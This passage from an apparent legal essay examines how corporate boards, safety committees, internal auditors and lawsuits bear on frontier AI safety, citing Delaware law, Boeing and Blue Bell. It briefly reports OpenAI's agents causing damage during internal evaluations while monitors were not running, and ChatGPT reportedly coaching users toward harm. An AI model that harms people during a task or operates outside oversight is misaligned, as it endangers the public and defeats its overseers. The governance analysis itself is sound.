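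The second row has become more important since March 2025, when Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records. Stockholders can now usually get minutes, board presentations and similar formal documents, but not directors' emails. Minutes that say only that the board "discussed safety" would help neither stockholders nor directors much. Useful minutes would attach the staff's recommendation, name anyone who disagreed with it and record which test result, if any, would have led the board to wait.

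Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, according to Moran. A stockholder needed only one share to bring an oversight suit over later events, but needed $2 million of stock to sue over how the board balanced competing interests. A lawyer whose client owns a few shares therefore has a reason to present a safety complaint as a failure of oversight.

Two changes to the example would remove most of the differences between the companies. First, if the developer's legally required framework forbids releasing the model without the safeguards, none of the three boards may approve the release while that rule stands. Second, if managers release the model without showing the board the test results, no director has made a decision that the business judgment rule or the PBC statute could protect. A court would instead ask, for all three companies, whether the board had a working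 system for hearing about such results.

The oversight duty thus gives a board strong reasons to learn about the danger but does not specify what it must do next. Directors of an ordinary company who read the report, discuss it seriously and release the model anyway are much less likely to be held liable than directors who never saw it, even if the attack follows.

### Safety committees, auditors and the problem of expertise

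Few of these duties help if nobody on the board is responsible for requesting test results. Fan and Nguyen therefore want legislators to amend company law to require every AI startup to have a board safety committee. They regard the special structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as full of conflicts, and argue that a mandatory committee would address the safety worries that led founders to create those structures.

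A committee would give safety staff a fixed audience and make it difficult for directors to claim that safety was somebody else's job. It would also produce minutes that stockholders can inspect, and it would cost little compared with a foundation or a trust. But the proposal covers startups, not Google and Meta, which make some of the most powerful models. A change to Delaware law alone would also miss companies incorporated elsewhere, such as SpaceX. A federal law, or a state law that applies to every developer doing business in the state, would avoid that problem.

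A committee's membership and powers matter more than its existence. A committee is unlikely to resist a founder for long if the founder can remove its members, as at Meta and SpaceX. OpenAI's SSC can halt a release and belongs to the foundation's board, so it is considerably stronger than anything the Boeing settlement required. A legislature that wanted committees to do more than receive reports could give them the power to halt releases, and could prohibit managers from removing a member during a dispute.

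Internal audit addresses a different weakness, which is that directors mostly see what managers send them. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work, and in banks and other large companies they report to a board committee instead of to the managers they examine. The EU code treats such checks as part of managing severe risks. An internal auditor could have found, without having to predict what the agents would do, that OpenAI's monitors were not running on its cybersecurity evaluations. Such auditors need access to the research systems and enough technical skill to know what to look for. They are less independent than outside assessors because the company employs them, but outside assessors usually see less, as the terms of OpenAI's agreement with Apollo suggest.

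The most common objection to giving boards a larger role is that directors don't understand AI. A retired general or a former chief executive cannot tell whether a test of cyber capabilities was any good, so managers may be able to reassure them with a confident presentation. Directors could also cause harm by delaying a safe model over an alarming result that an expert would recognize as an error.

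Delaware law partly answers this objection by letting directors rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care. Blue Bell's board needed to ask what the listeria tests had found, but it could rely on such experts and so did not need a microbiologist among its members. Similarly, a director with no technical training can ask the safety staff whether they recommend the release, what would have changed their minds and who disagreed. Those questions would have been useful at OpenAI in July 2026, before the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

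General questions are not enough when the experts disagree or all work for the chief executive. Boeing's commitment to three directors with relevant experience is a sensible response, and an AI developer could make a similar one. But suitable people are scarce, and many own stock in a frontier developer or have worked for one, as Paul Christiano of the SSC has. A committee could partly avoid this problem by hiring technical advisers who report to it rather than to management. That would cost a few million dollars a year, far less than a $5 billion delay.

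### Harm to the public and the suit to freeze AI development

Even with these reforms, a derivative suit would compensate the company rather than the outsiders who were harmed. If the model in the example causes $100 billion of damage, stockholders can try to recover the company's $20 billion loss from its directors. If Boeing's settlement is any guide, insurers might pay a few hundred million, about 1% of that loss. If the company escaped liability and earned its $5 billion, it would have no loss for stockholders to recover, even though outsiders would have suffered the same damage.

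People outside the company have to use other laws. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* identifies them as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their complaint relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs sue over business practices that violate other laws or public policy. According to Athrappully, the nonprofits accuse the developers of creating a public nuisance, violating the state's policies on safe AI development and endangering the security of computer systems. They also cite a California law that prevents a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously.

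News reports differ on how much the plaintiffs want to stop. Athrappully describes an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than a company's best current model. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* adds a ban on work toward AI that continuously improves itself without human oversight. On either account, the developers could keep selling their existing models, but the order would cover training and internal use, where OpenAI's agents did their damage and where many board procedures don't apply. The plaintiffs also don't have to prove what any director knew.

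The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property themselves, as the unfair competition law requires of private plaintiffs. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organization can sometimes rely on such a loss. They must then persuade a judge that future harm is likely enough to justify stopping five companies' research, though much of their evidence is the companies' own warnings. If they succeed, someone will have to decide whether one model is "more capable" than another when it is better at some tasks and worse at others. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

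Public officials do not have to show a loss of their own. California's attorney general made the same two basic claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack four days later. Florida had sued in June and wants a court to hold Altman personally liable for harm to its residents, which would be a heavier sanction than any Boeing director suffered. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that in September Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure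 that those models are aligned with human values.
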